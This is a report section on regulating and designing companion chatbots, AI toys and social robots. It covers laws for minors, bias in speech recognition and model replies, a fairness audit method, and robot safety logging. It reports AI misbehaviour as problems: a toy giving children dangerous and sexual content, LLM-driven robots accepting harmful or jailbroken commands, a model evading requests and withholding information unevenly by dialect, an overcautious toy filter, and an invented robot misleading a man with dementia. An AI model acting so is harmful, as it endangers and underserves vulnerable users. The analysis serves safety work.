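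SB 1119 also deletes the rules for minors in SB 243, California's earlier law. Those rules include a reminder every three hours to take a break and a requirement to prevent sexually explicit images. SB 1119 sets no delayed date for the deletion, and California laws ordinarily take effect on 1 January. Read literally, the text seems to leave minors without either the old rules or the new ones for the first half of 2027. Operators should keep following the old rules in the meantime.

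### New York's S9051B

New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers far more products. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. That includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else.

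The law lists twelve unsafe features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them. It may not offer personal opinions, flatter, or ask about the user's emotions beyond directly answering a prompt. The list also includes sexually explicit material, promoting self-harm and encouraging secrecy.

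Operators must withhold these features from each user until they have established that the user is an adult. Unless state regulations provide otherwise, they can take a user's word about age only if the user claims to be a minor. An operator that relies on an adult birth date typed into a phone could therefore satisfy California but probably not New York. New York also requires operators to offer more than one way to prove age, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the information immediately afterwards. Its attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

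It is hard to tell where ordinary kindness becomes illegal. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The chatbot may be encouraging her or breaking the ban on flattery. The definition covers a feature that produces such output "at any point" in an interaction, so one sentence might be enough to break the ban. California's "reasonable measures" standard at least lets a careful company cite the precautions it took.

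The New York law's limits on memory are a more serious problem. The law bars a chatbot from using what a minor told it about her health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it, and the law might prevent the chatbot from warning her.

The same rule could weaken a crisis protocol. Suppose a girl says on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are in a packet. The chatbot needs Monday's message to understand Tuesday's. The law has no safety exception, whereas California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe. Even asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" might count as an unsolicited question about her emotions. The attorney general seems very unlikely to sue over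 that question, but operators shouldn't have to guess, and the attorney general can issue rules that settle it.

### Connecticut and China

Several accounts of Connecticut's law describe a much stricter test than the one the state enacted. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) reports that operators may not offer a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" harmful behaviour such as romantic interaction. Tobey and colleagues repeated this claim in September. The test appears in the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of an earlier version of the bill.

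The difference matters because almost any language model can produce almost any sentence. A chatbot that gave one romantic reply in a million would fail a literal "capable of" test, so DLA Piper concluded that the law might work as a ban on chatbots for minors. The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), requires operators to take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviours. Companies can comply with that, perhaps too easily, since the industry has few settled standards.

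The Connecticut rules take effect in January 2027. Operators must follow them for anyone they know, or have grounds to think, is a minor. The rules cover romance, excessive praise intended to prolong a conversation, and simulated loneliness or guilt when a child wants to leave. Operators must also offer parents and minors tools to manage screen time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

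Since July 2026, China has banned services that offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, which goes further than any American state. CGTN (2026) reports that providers also need a parent's consent for children under 14, and Latham & Watkins add that they must verify age and offer a minor mode with time limits and parental controls. The ban on virtual relatives is the more unusual part. It would stop a company from selling a lonely child a virtual older sister, but also from letting a bereaved child talk to an imitation of her grandmother. Some families might find such an imitation comforting, though a child is poorly placed to judge whether it is helping her grieve.

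### The case against restrictions

Opponents argue that restrictions will cut teenagers off from useful help. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) said an earlier draft of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools and cover educational products. The enacted version is open to a similar complaint, because a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson arguably presents itself as a human character. Governor Gavin Newsom made the broader argument when he vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025. In his veto message, reprinted by the California Legislature, he objected to preparing young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

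Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help young people. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those called it helpful. But people also rate flattery as helpful, and the survey did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved. Chatbots can also give this kind of help without most of the banned behaviours. For example, a chatbot can explain to a bullied boy how to report the bullying without claiming to be his friend, and SB 1119 explicitly permits information about bullying and abuse.

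Sepe (2026), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, would limit New York's rules to children under 13, to preserve teenagers' access to information. A 17-year-old does need more freedom than a ten-year-old, and laws that treat them alike are crude. But the boy in Florida was 14 and Adam Raine was 16, so rules for children under 13 would not have covered either of them. Looser settings for older teenagers would address Sepe's concern better.

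Besides the risk of leaked documents, age checks may also make users less candid. A woman who would tell a chatbot about her abusive husband may not do so after showing it her passport. New York's anonymous option helps if users believe it is anonymous.

The last objection is that teenagers will move to worse products. The closest evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) found that after American states required these checks, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The data don't separate minors from adults, and a teenager may be less willing to abandon a familiar companion than a pornography site. Still, the risk looks real, especially where an operator shuts teenagers out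 instead of offering them a restricted version worth using.

Time limits may also work less well than hoped. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of video game play in China and found no credible evidence that the country's 2019 limits for minors had reduced heavy play. They couldn't see players' ages, so they might have missed a fall among children. Young users can also easily evade a two-hour cap on one company's chatbots by opening another company's app.

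Better evidence could come soon, because New York's law takes effect six months before California's main duties and many states will have no such rules. If researchers start surveying teenagers in all these states now about their sleep, friends and which chatbots they use, they could find out whether the restrictions help and what teenagers turn to instead.

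## Avoiding worse treatment of some groups

Laws now require chatbots to treat children differently from adults. Chatbots also treat adults differently according to their accent, race or disability, usually without any designer having decided that they should. The result can be poorer service, stereotyped or demeaning replies, a design that some people can't use at all, or safeguards that miss real distress or block harmless requests. (Robots can also discriminate in how they move and act, but most of the evidence concerns what systems hear and say.)

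### Voices that systems mishear

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaces, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "I do not want to be alone tonight" and the system drops "not", the error rate is only one in eight, but the sentence now means the opposite.

In 2020, researchers tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in grammar and vocabulary can't explain it. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples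 from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial speech recognition systems on recordings from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. The choice of supplier mattered more than the speaker's group. Amazon's system made fewer errors with African American speakers (9%) than the other three made with white speakers (14–21%). Designers who buy speech recognition can therefore help many users just by testing suppliers' systems on the voices of the people who will use the product.

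Newer speech recognisers don't reliably close the gap in error rates between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a mainstream American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two sets. Choosing the worst accent overstates the typical gap, and with only 16 systems a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But a newer system can be far worse for some people. In one set, the error rate for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 percentage points higher with a Meta system than with an earlier one from OpenAI.

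Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined which features of speech cause the errors. They studied 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers who sometimes shortened the end of a word ("tes'" for "test") or left out "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Leaving out the verb reduced the accuracy of the whole transcript more than shortening a word did. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce the extra errors that came with either feature. Balanced training data may not be enough either. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish, a language with little recorded speech to train on, in which a system trained equally on each dialect still performed better on some dialects than on others.

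Some newer models skip the transcript and respond directly to the sound, so they can react to an accent even when they recognize every word. Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, put the same 40 questions to three such models in six accents, each with a male and a female voice. They counted the quarter of each model's replies that were least related to the question as low quality. The share of low-quality replies ranged from 15% to 33% across the combinations of accent and gender. With 40 replies in each combination, that is a difference of about seven replies, and it was not statistically significant. Each combination also had only one voice, so one odd recording could look like an effect of accent. Some replies were plainly bad, though, including one that asked the speaker to repeat the question in English, which a listener called "very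 rude".

Companies can't rely on complaints to find these problems, because people who blame themselves for a system's failures are unlikely to report them. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Participants described switching dialects and exaggerating their pronunciation to make voice systems work. They recognised that the systems had not been designed for them, yet often blamed themselves when the systems failed.

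### Stereotyped advice and characters

People may also get different answers when they mention a disability. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 expert-level questions, with and without an earlier mention of a disability, and compared 65,000 pairs of answers. In one pair, the user asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which prices financial options. Without the earlier mention, the model gave the derivation. When the user had first asked about a screen reader, software that reads a screen aloud, the model gave no equations and compared options to insurance.

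On average, mentioning a disability lowered the answer's reading level by 0.86 school grades. Human raters preferred the answer given without the mention in 82% of 300 comparisons. The study's main measures of lost technical content are less convincing, because they count losses but not gains. A model's answers vary between runs, so these measures would show some loss even if mentioning a disability made no difference.

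Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, generated 345,000 replies from six models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised against social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found this advice affirming while others found it infantilising. Such advice is especially risky from a companion chatbot, because a user who avoids social events may well talk to the chatbot instead.

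Designers can also build stereotypes into the chatbot's own character, as XiaoIce's makers did by making the chatbot an endlessly sympathetic young woman. In 2023, Meta introduced an AI profile called Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta removed its AI profiles after they attracted wide attention in 2025.

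A chatbot character can turn out stereotyped even if its designer didn't write a stereotype into it. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave three models only a character's race, gender, income and age, then had them fill in psychological questionnaires in character. On a submissiveness scale from 16 to 80, Asian men scored 5 to 12 points higher than otherwise identical white men in every model. Differences in aggression varied more by model. In Ministral-14B, Indigenous men scored 32.5 points higher than white men on a scale from 29 to 145, while GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between them. Lower-income characters scored higher on both aggression and submissiveness in all three models. Questionnaire answers may not match how a character behaves in a long chat, but they are easy to collect and can warn designers of a problem.

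The researchers also had 12 users of AI companions try two chatbots, one instructed to bring up its assigned race and one instructed that it had none. Most preferred the second, and some thought it portrayed the race better. A company that wants a character with a particular background should therefore start by designing an individual and have people from that background review the conversations.

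### Design that shuts people out

*I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a disability. A chatbot that treats everyone fairly in what it writes can still be useless to many of them. A deaf child can't talk to a toy that has no screen or captions. Someone who stammers may never finish a sentence if the system treats each pause as the end of a turn.

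The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines cover much of the basic design of apps and websites. They require text with enough contrast, controls that work from a keyboard, and status messages that a screen reader can announce. Designers also need to apply them to safety features. A pop-up reminder that a blind user can't find or close may lock them out of the conversation, and a deaf user can't use a crisis line that only takes voice calls.

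Offering every feature in both speech and text solves several of these problems. Designers should also let people slow down speech, extend time limits and choose plain language. People should not need a diagnosis to use any of these options.

Speakers of some languages can also get worse treatment. A companion may be fluent in a language even though nobody has tested its crisis protocol in that language. The company should then either test the protocol with speakers of the language or not promote the companion to them, because its fluency gives users a reason to trust it with things it can't handle.

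### Safeguards that misfire

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two models complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated his race or nationality. In others, he didn't state his identity, and the instructions were in African American English, Singapore English (Singlish) or standard English. One model, Gemma-3-12B, often failed to complete the sentence. In 98% of these cases, it evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt, without explicitly refusing.

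Gemma evaded 95 requests in plain standard English, 116 in African American English and 16 in Singlish. It evaded 630 when the user said he was Black, and a combined 848 when users said they were white or Singaporean, so most of the increase seems to come from adding any sentence about the user. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect turns off safety filters that a stated identity turns on. That may fit the Singlish result, but it doesn't fit African American English, which led to more evasions than standard English. Saying "Black" instead of "white" still raised the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points, and nothing about the requests justified that.

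Haq and Saldías also describe earlier tests in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles mentioned limited English, little education or a home outside the United States. The models withheld information from these users more often, and their replies were more condescending. Haq and Saldías also cite work showing that filters for harmful content disproportionately flag text in African American English.

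There seems to be no published comparison of how well companion chatbots detect a crisis in different dialects. An overall detection rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 150,000 users are at risk, and 15,000 of them speak a dialect in which the chatbot detects only 70% of crises, compared with 90% for everyone else. Its overall rate is 88%, but it misses 4,500 of the dialect speakers, instead of the 1,500 it would miss at the 90% rate.

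### An audit with matched conversations

Designers can look for all these problems by comparing conversations that are the same except for one feature of the user. Suppose a team wants to know whether its companion responds equally well to distress in African American English and in standard English. The audit could go like this:

1. **Choose the groups with the people concerned.** The team should pay dialect speakers, disabled users and their organisations to help decide whom to test and which situations tend to go wrong.
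2. **Write matched conversations that differ in one feature.** Native speakers should write the dialect versions. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, cite evidence that dialect produced by mechanical rules harms a model's performance much less than dialect written by people, so artificial text may hide a problem. The rest of the conversation must match too. If one version begins with a question about a screen reader, the other should begin with a question about some other software. The team should also run some conversations twice without any change, to see how much the replies vary by chance.
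3. **Define failure before reading the replies.** Here, failure might mean that the chatbot doesn't ask about suicide after a clear warning sign. For stereotyped advice, Wohn and colleagues first checked that the models' recommendations changed when a user claimed the stereotypical trait or its opposite. A scenario in which nothing changes can't reveal the stereotype.
4. **Score blind.** Scorers should see the reply with a neutral summary of the user's message, so that they can't tell which group it came from. Members of the group should separately judge the full conversations for tone, since condescension may be obvious only in context.
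5. **Test combinations of traits.** In one of the speech models that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested, replies to an Eastern European woman's voice matched the question better than replies to a man's (0.77 against 0.65 on a measure of similarity). An average for the accent would have hidden this.
6. **Repair the fault and test everyone again.** The team might add training examples with the features that cause errors, change supplier, or have the chatbot check what it heard ("Did you say you *don't* want to be alone?"). A repair for one group can introduce errors for another.

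### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose the chatbot fails in 5% of conversations with one group and 7% with another. If each group has a million such conversations a year, the second group suffers 20,000 more failures. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of conversations needed per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

This assumes that every conversation is independent. Matching conversations in pairs can reduce the number needed if the same conversations tend to fail for both groups. If 4% of pairs fail in both versions, 3% only in the second and 1% only in the first, about 780 pairs are enough.

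Reusing a few scenarios has the opposite effect. Upadhyay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between their scores for answers to the same question. If the differences in this audit were as closely correlated, running 110 scenarios 20 times each would yield 2,200 pairs but only as much information as 2,200 / (1 + 19 × 0.45), or about 230, independent pairs. A team should therefore write more scenarios rather than repeat the ones it has.

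Testing all 36 combinations of six accents, two genders and three age bands would take about 79,000 conversations, at 2,200 per group. Comparing one group with each of the other 35 at the 5% significance level would also give an 83% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. The team can screen all the combinations automatically, then check the worst results with new conversations and human scorers.

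### Equal replies or equally useful ones

Some of the differences a matched audit finds are good. A blind user who asks about a chart needs a description of it, and a deaf user in a crisis needs a text service. Giving them the same reply as everyone else would serve them poorly. The Black–Scholes answer was bad for a different reason, since a screen reader can read properly formatted equations aloud. Upadhyay and colleagues sensibly suggest adapting the format to a disability but simplifying the content only when the user asks.

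That rule works less well for personal advice, where content and circumstances are hard to separate. One autistic man may find parties exhausting and want the chatbot to take that into account, while another may be tired of people assuming that he does. If either asks whether to go to a party, the chatbot should ask what he wants from the evening before recommending that he stay at home.

Dialect raises a similar problem. De Timmerman and colleagues gave three model configurations 100 excerpts from real conversations in African American English. The best configuration recognised five of the dialect's grammatical features well, scoring 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false detections. But when the models wrote the next turn of the conversation, only 5–7.5% of their turns contained any of these features, compared with 14% of human turns.

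The researchers see this as a failure to accommodate the speaker, but the models were continuing a transcript, and users may not want a chatbot to talk as they do. De Timmerman and colleagues cite work in which telling a model to match a user's dialect increased stereotyping. In another study they cite, speakers of African American English liked chatbots less when the chatbots used more of its features. The best default is for a chatbot to understand the dialect fully, never correct it unasked, and reply in its own ordinary style unless the user asks it to write differently.

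### Measuring gaps without collecting too much

A company can't compare groups of real users without knowing who belongs to each, but race, health and sexual orientation are among the things people most want to keep private. European data protection law specially protects all three. Inferring them from users' voices or chats is the worst solution, because it creates a sensitive record that they never agreed to and that may be wrong.

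Matched test conversations avoid most of this problem because they need no data about users. But they can miss faults that appear only in real use, so the company also needs evidence from real conversations. It could pay volunteers to describe themselves and share selected conversations, then store the descriptions separately from their accounts and delete them after the audit. Volunteers will differ from other users, and some groups may have too few volunteers for precise measurement, but this is still better than requiring every user to state their race.

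### When a gap should stop a release

The company should set its limits before it sees the results. For grave failures, such as missing a suicide threat, it should set a minimum standard that the chatbot must meet for every group. If the chatbot falls below that standard for any group, the company should hold the release, even if the average result is good. It should also hold any update that makes crisis responses worse for any group.

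For milder failures, the size of the gap between groups can be a poor guide to whether a company should release an update. Suppose the current version misunderstands 10% of requests from one group and 12% from another, and an update would cut these rates to 4% and 8%. The gap would double from two percentage points to four, but both groups would be better off, so the company should release the update and set a date for reducing the remaining gap. If the update instead produced rates of 4% and 13%, it would help the first group but make the service worse for the second, and the company should fix that before release.

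A finding of "no significant difference" between groups is not enough to pass an audit, because the audit may be too small to detect a gap. If 200 independent conversations per group show a 5% failure rate in both groups, the true gap could still be about four points in either direction. With 2,200 per group, the margin is about 1.3 points. The company should release the system only when the data rule out a gap larger than its limit, and otherwise keep testing.

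Delaying a release can harm the people the delay is meant to protect. If a voice feature mishears people with a particular accent, holding it back also keeps it from blind users who need speech. When the errors are only annoying, the company could release the feature with a clear warning and an easy way to switch to text. Those safeguards aren't enough to justify release if a misheard word could make the system miss a cry for help.

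## Further duties for robots and toys

Designers of social robots have all the duties of chatbot designers, plus others that arise because a robot has a body. A robot can injure people, for example by mishearing a user and then driving into them or handing them the wrong pills. It also carries cameras and microphones into rooms where people undress and argue. People hug robots and sleep beside them. Many users are small children or people with dementia, who may not understand a notice that they are talking to an AI.

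### What a body changes

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, expect social robots to have more accidents per machine than industrial ones, because factory robots mostly work in cages with trained operators, while social robots meet toddlers and adults with little or no training. Nobody can check this prediction yet, because hardly anyone collects the figures. The researchers knew of one child whose leg a shopping-mall security robot had bruised, and only because a newspaper reported it.

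Physical presence also affects how people respond. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots in the room were generally more persuasive and better liked than animated characters or the same robots on video. People responded similarly to on-screen robots and animated characters, so the effect seems to come from sharing a room with the machine.

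The evidence on disclosure to robots is mixed. Axelsson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people disclosed more to a wellbeing robot than to a smart speaker, and only the robot improved their mood. In three experiments by Laban and colleagues (2021), people disclosed more to another person than to a robot or a voice assistant. Axelsson and colleagues also cite a study in which people told a robot more when they were stressed, lonely or in a low mood. People may therefore disclose the most to a robot when they are easiest to exploit.

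People can also trust robots too much. Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it navigate badly. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) had children aged seven to nine answer easy visual questions after a group of small robots gave wrong answers. About three-quarters of the children's errors matched the robots' answers, while adults resisted. Neither experiment compared the robots with a screen, so we can't tell how much the robots' physical bodies contributed. There is even less direct evidence on whether people become more attached to a robot than to a chatbot over months.

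### AI toys

The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested toys with built-in chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened in longer conversations. OpenAI cut off the manufacturer's access to its models, and the manufacturer, FoloToy, withdrew the bear but resumed sales within weeks. Some of the toys also acted dismayed when a tester wanted to stop playing, much as companion apps do. PIRG tested only a few toys and deliberately tested their limits, so its report can't show how often children hear such responses.

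A toy can also fail by being too cautious. Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched young children play with Gabbo, a talking soft toy, for their project *AI in the Early Years* (2026). When one child told Gabbo "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow its guidelines. The reply came from a safety filter written for adults, and its wording was too hard for a small child to understand.

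Children's conversations with toys can also leak. WIRED reported in January 2026 that Bondu, which makes a talking dinosaur, had left about 50,000 chat transcripts open to anyone with a Google account. The company fixed the problem quickly after two security researchers reported it.

Toy safety law was mostly written to protect children from choking, sharp edges and poisonous paint. Germany banned the doll My Friend Cayla in 2017 by treating it as a concealed listening device. The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health, but it applies only from August 2030. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots, to give regulators time to write rules.

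A toy for a four-year-old doesn't need to make up what it says. If it chooses from 2,000 stored lines, a few people can read them all before it goes on sale. The child gets less variety, but the company avoids most of the failures PIRG found. Such a toy may still offer children an alternative to screens, as makers of AI toys argue theirs do. It should also listen only while the child squeezes its paw, so that it doesn't record the rest of the family.

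### Robots for older people

The largest trial of Paro, the robotic seal, involved 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes (Moyle and colleagues, 2017). For ten weeks, some residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week, some had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest received their usual care. Compared with usual care, Paro increased pleasure and reduced agitation on one measure but not on another. The only difference between Paro and the switched-off seal was that residents looked at Paro and talked to it more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, which costs far less than a robot.

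The evidence for talking robots is more limited. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested Pepper, a humanoid robot, in care homes in England and Japan for up to 18 hours per resident over two weeks. Emotional wellbeing improved compared with usual care, but loneliness did not change significantly. Only 33 residents completed the trial, and two weeks is too short for the novelty to wear off.

The main objection to such robots is that they will replace human care, as in the care home that Sparrow and Sparrow imagined. The evidence from Japan so far suggests otherwise. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) found that nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mostly on less secure contracts, but these robots were largely for lifting and monitoring, not for company. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a home where robots made extra work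 for the staff. One resident tried to pull off Paro's fur, and another refused to eat or go to bed without the robot.

A robot that needed no supervision would be more tempting to a care home owner who wants to cut costs. The maker can't control staffing, but it can refuse to advertise the robot as a way to save on staff. It can also ask each home to record how long staff spend talking with residents before and after the robot arrives. If that time falls, the robot is replacing care, even if nobody has lost a job.

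Staff also worry about ordinary accidents. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), the main physical safety concern was a robot that accompanies residents to the therapy room. It would have to recognise how steady each person was and work with the care staff. Caregivers, therapists and relatives also wanted residents to feel secure around it.

### Robots driven by language models

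Many newer robots use a language model to interpret requests and choose actions. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several models on decisions a robot might face. The models labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy, and one suggested that a robot should show disgust towards people of certain religions. Every model accepted at least one seriously harmful instruction. Some approved taking away a user's mobility aid or threatening office workers with a kitchen knife.

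These were written answers from models that are now old, and no robot acted on them. Later, Robey and colleagues (2024) used adversarial prompts to make three robotic systems, including a commercial robot dog, accept harmful commands in every category they tried. In *SafeAgentBench*, which simulates household tasks, the most cautious system refused only about 10% of the hazardous tasks that spelled out each step. Sermanet and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind got better results by giving models written rules for robots. With the best set, the models' judgments matched the desired ones 84.3% of the time. Current models are probably better, but a household robot that got even 1% of its judgments wrong would make several mistakes a day.

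Limits on speed and force are necessary but can't prevent every harm. For example, a robot could stay within them while rolling a wheelchair out of its owner's reach. The designer therefore also needs a fixed list of actions that the language model can't authorise, such as moving a mobility aid away from its user or locking a door.

### What ISO 13482 requires

The main international safety standard for such machines is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them. Manufacturers must identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, first through design, then protective measures, and finally warnings and instructions. They must also consider wrong decisions by the robot and differences in users' knowledge and physical condition.

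A typical protective measure is to make the robot slow down when someone enters a zone around it and stop when they enter a smaller zone. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops after 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. A person walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers another 1.2 metres in that time, so the stopping zone must reach at least 1.9 metres. Halving the robot's speed cuts this to about 0.9 metres, which is far more practical in a kitchen. When ISO published the standard, no comprehensive, internationally recognised limits existed for pain or injury in a collision, so manufacturers had to decide for themselves how hard a robot may bump a frail person.

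The standard barely covers psychological harm. It lists hazards due to "stress, posture and usage", but none of its headings mentions attachment, deception or dependence. Axelsson and colleagues conclude that it does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a separate heading for mental stress and adds requirements on cyber security and data privacy, but it also has no heading for attachment or dependence. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the new edition as awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained current.

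The definition of harm behind these standards would allow them to cover more. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports that ISO and its sister body, the IEC, removed the word "physical" from that definition, partly to include unreasonable psychological stress. Jae-Seong Lee argues in Robotics Center's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026) that testing a robot by itself can't establish that it is safe, because the robot changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot does next.

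Toys and medical robots fall outside both the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482. Winfield and Studley (2023) say in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that a care robot in a British care home arguably comes under the workplace safety regulator, while the same robot in a private house has no regulatory oversight. The claim about private houses is too strong for the European Union, where machinery must meet basic safety requirements before sale. Following the European version of ISO 13482 can create a presumption that a robot meets them. But after the sale, no agency is responsible for investigating why a robot hurt someone at home.

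### The ethical black box

An ethical black box is a data logger for a social robot, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft open standard for one. The log contains one record that identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, one that summarises the log, and a long series of operating records. These can include:

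- the movements the robot's controller ordered, and those that actually happened
- readings from touch, distance, motion and temperature sensors
- battery level and Wi-Fi connection
- what the user said and what the robot answered, as text
- each decision, with a reason
- sound clips and camera images

The suggested recording interval is two seconds for movement and short-range sensors and ten seconds for images. The robot records speech and other events as they happen. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the log, so the log can't interfere with the robot.

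The draft makes most of the useful fields optional, including decisions and the reasons for them. A manufacturer could comply with a log that contains little more than the time. Any law requiring a black box would also have to specify what it must record.

Investigators use the log alongside witnesses and physical evidence. Winfield and colleagues propose why-because analysis, in which the team works backwards from the accident and tests each suspected cause by asking whether the next event would still have happened without it. They illustrate it with Rose, a fictional woman who falls while reaching for a high cupboard. Her robot did not cause the fall but failed to call for help. The log shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to her smart home hub and had announced the problem aloud to Rose, who probably didn't understand. Cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly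 damaged its sensors too.

### The log and privacy at home

Rose's log would also show when she got up, who visited and what she said. One of the draft's examples includes a 307,200-byte image every ten seconds, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day. A cheap 64-gigabyte card would hold more than three weeks of pictures from inside someone's home. The draft sets no rules about who may see them. A relative, an insurer or a violent partner might want to see them, and visitors may not know that the log exists.

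A good default is to keep the robot's connection status, decisions and sensor errors for 30 days, and to leave out images and sound unless the user chooses to include them. Investigators could have learned most of what they needed about Rose's fall from these records. Keeping sound and images for a minute and saving them only if the robot detects an accident would not have preserved the images, because Rose's robot never detected her fall. The conversation log should be encrypted and stay on the robot, and opening it should require both an investigator's key and the consent of the user or her representative.

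Aviation rules also allow information from major accident investigations to be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. Adopting this rule in full would be unfair to injured users, who may need the log to sue the manufacturer, so they should always be able to get their own copy.

### From the log to the cause

Arthur is an invented 81-year-old with dementia. His daughter finds him on the front path at seven in the morning with a broken wrist, and suspects that his companion robot knocked him over. The log contains these entries:

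| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | Wi-Fi | Disconnected |
| 02:41:10 | User's speech | Asks where Mary is |
| 02:41:12 | Decision | Use the backup language model, because there is no connection |
| 02:41:13 | Robot's reply | Mary is outside; offers to take him to her |
| 02:41:20–02:42:06 | Wheels | Drives from the bedroom to the front door |
| 02:42:30–02:43:30 | Temperature | Falls from 19°C to 12°C |
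| 02:44:00 | Decision | User not found; return to charger |

The wheel data show that the robot never crossed the doorstep, so it can't have hit Arthur on the path. (The motion sensor recorded no impact either, but a reading every two seconds could easily miss one.) The fall in temperature suggests that he opened the door at about 02:42, just after the robot reached it, and went out.

His daughter explains that Mary, his wife, died three years ago. The family had told the robot not to mention her death, because he grieved anew each time he heard of it. The main language model, which runs on the company's servers, handles the question by asking him about Mary. The small backup model on the robot had the family's instruction, but the rules against inventing an answer and against leading him to an outside door at night were stored on the servers.

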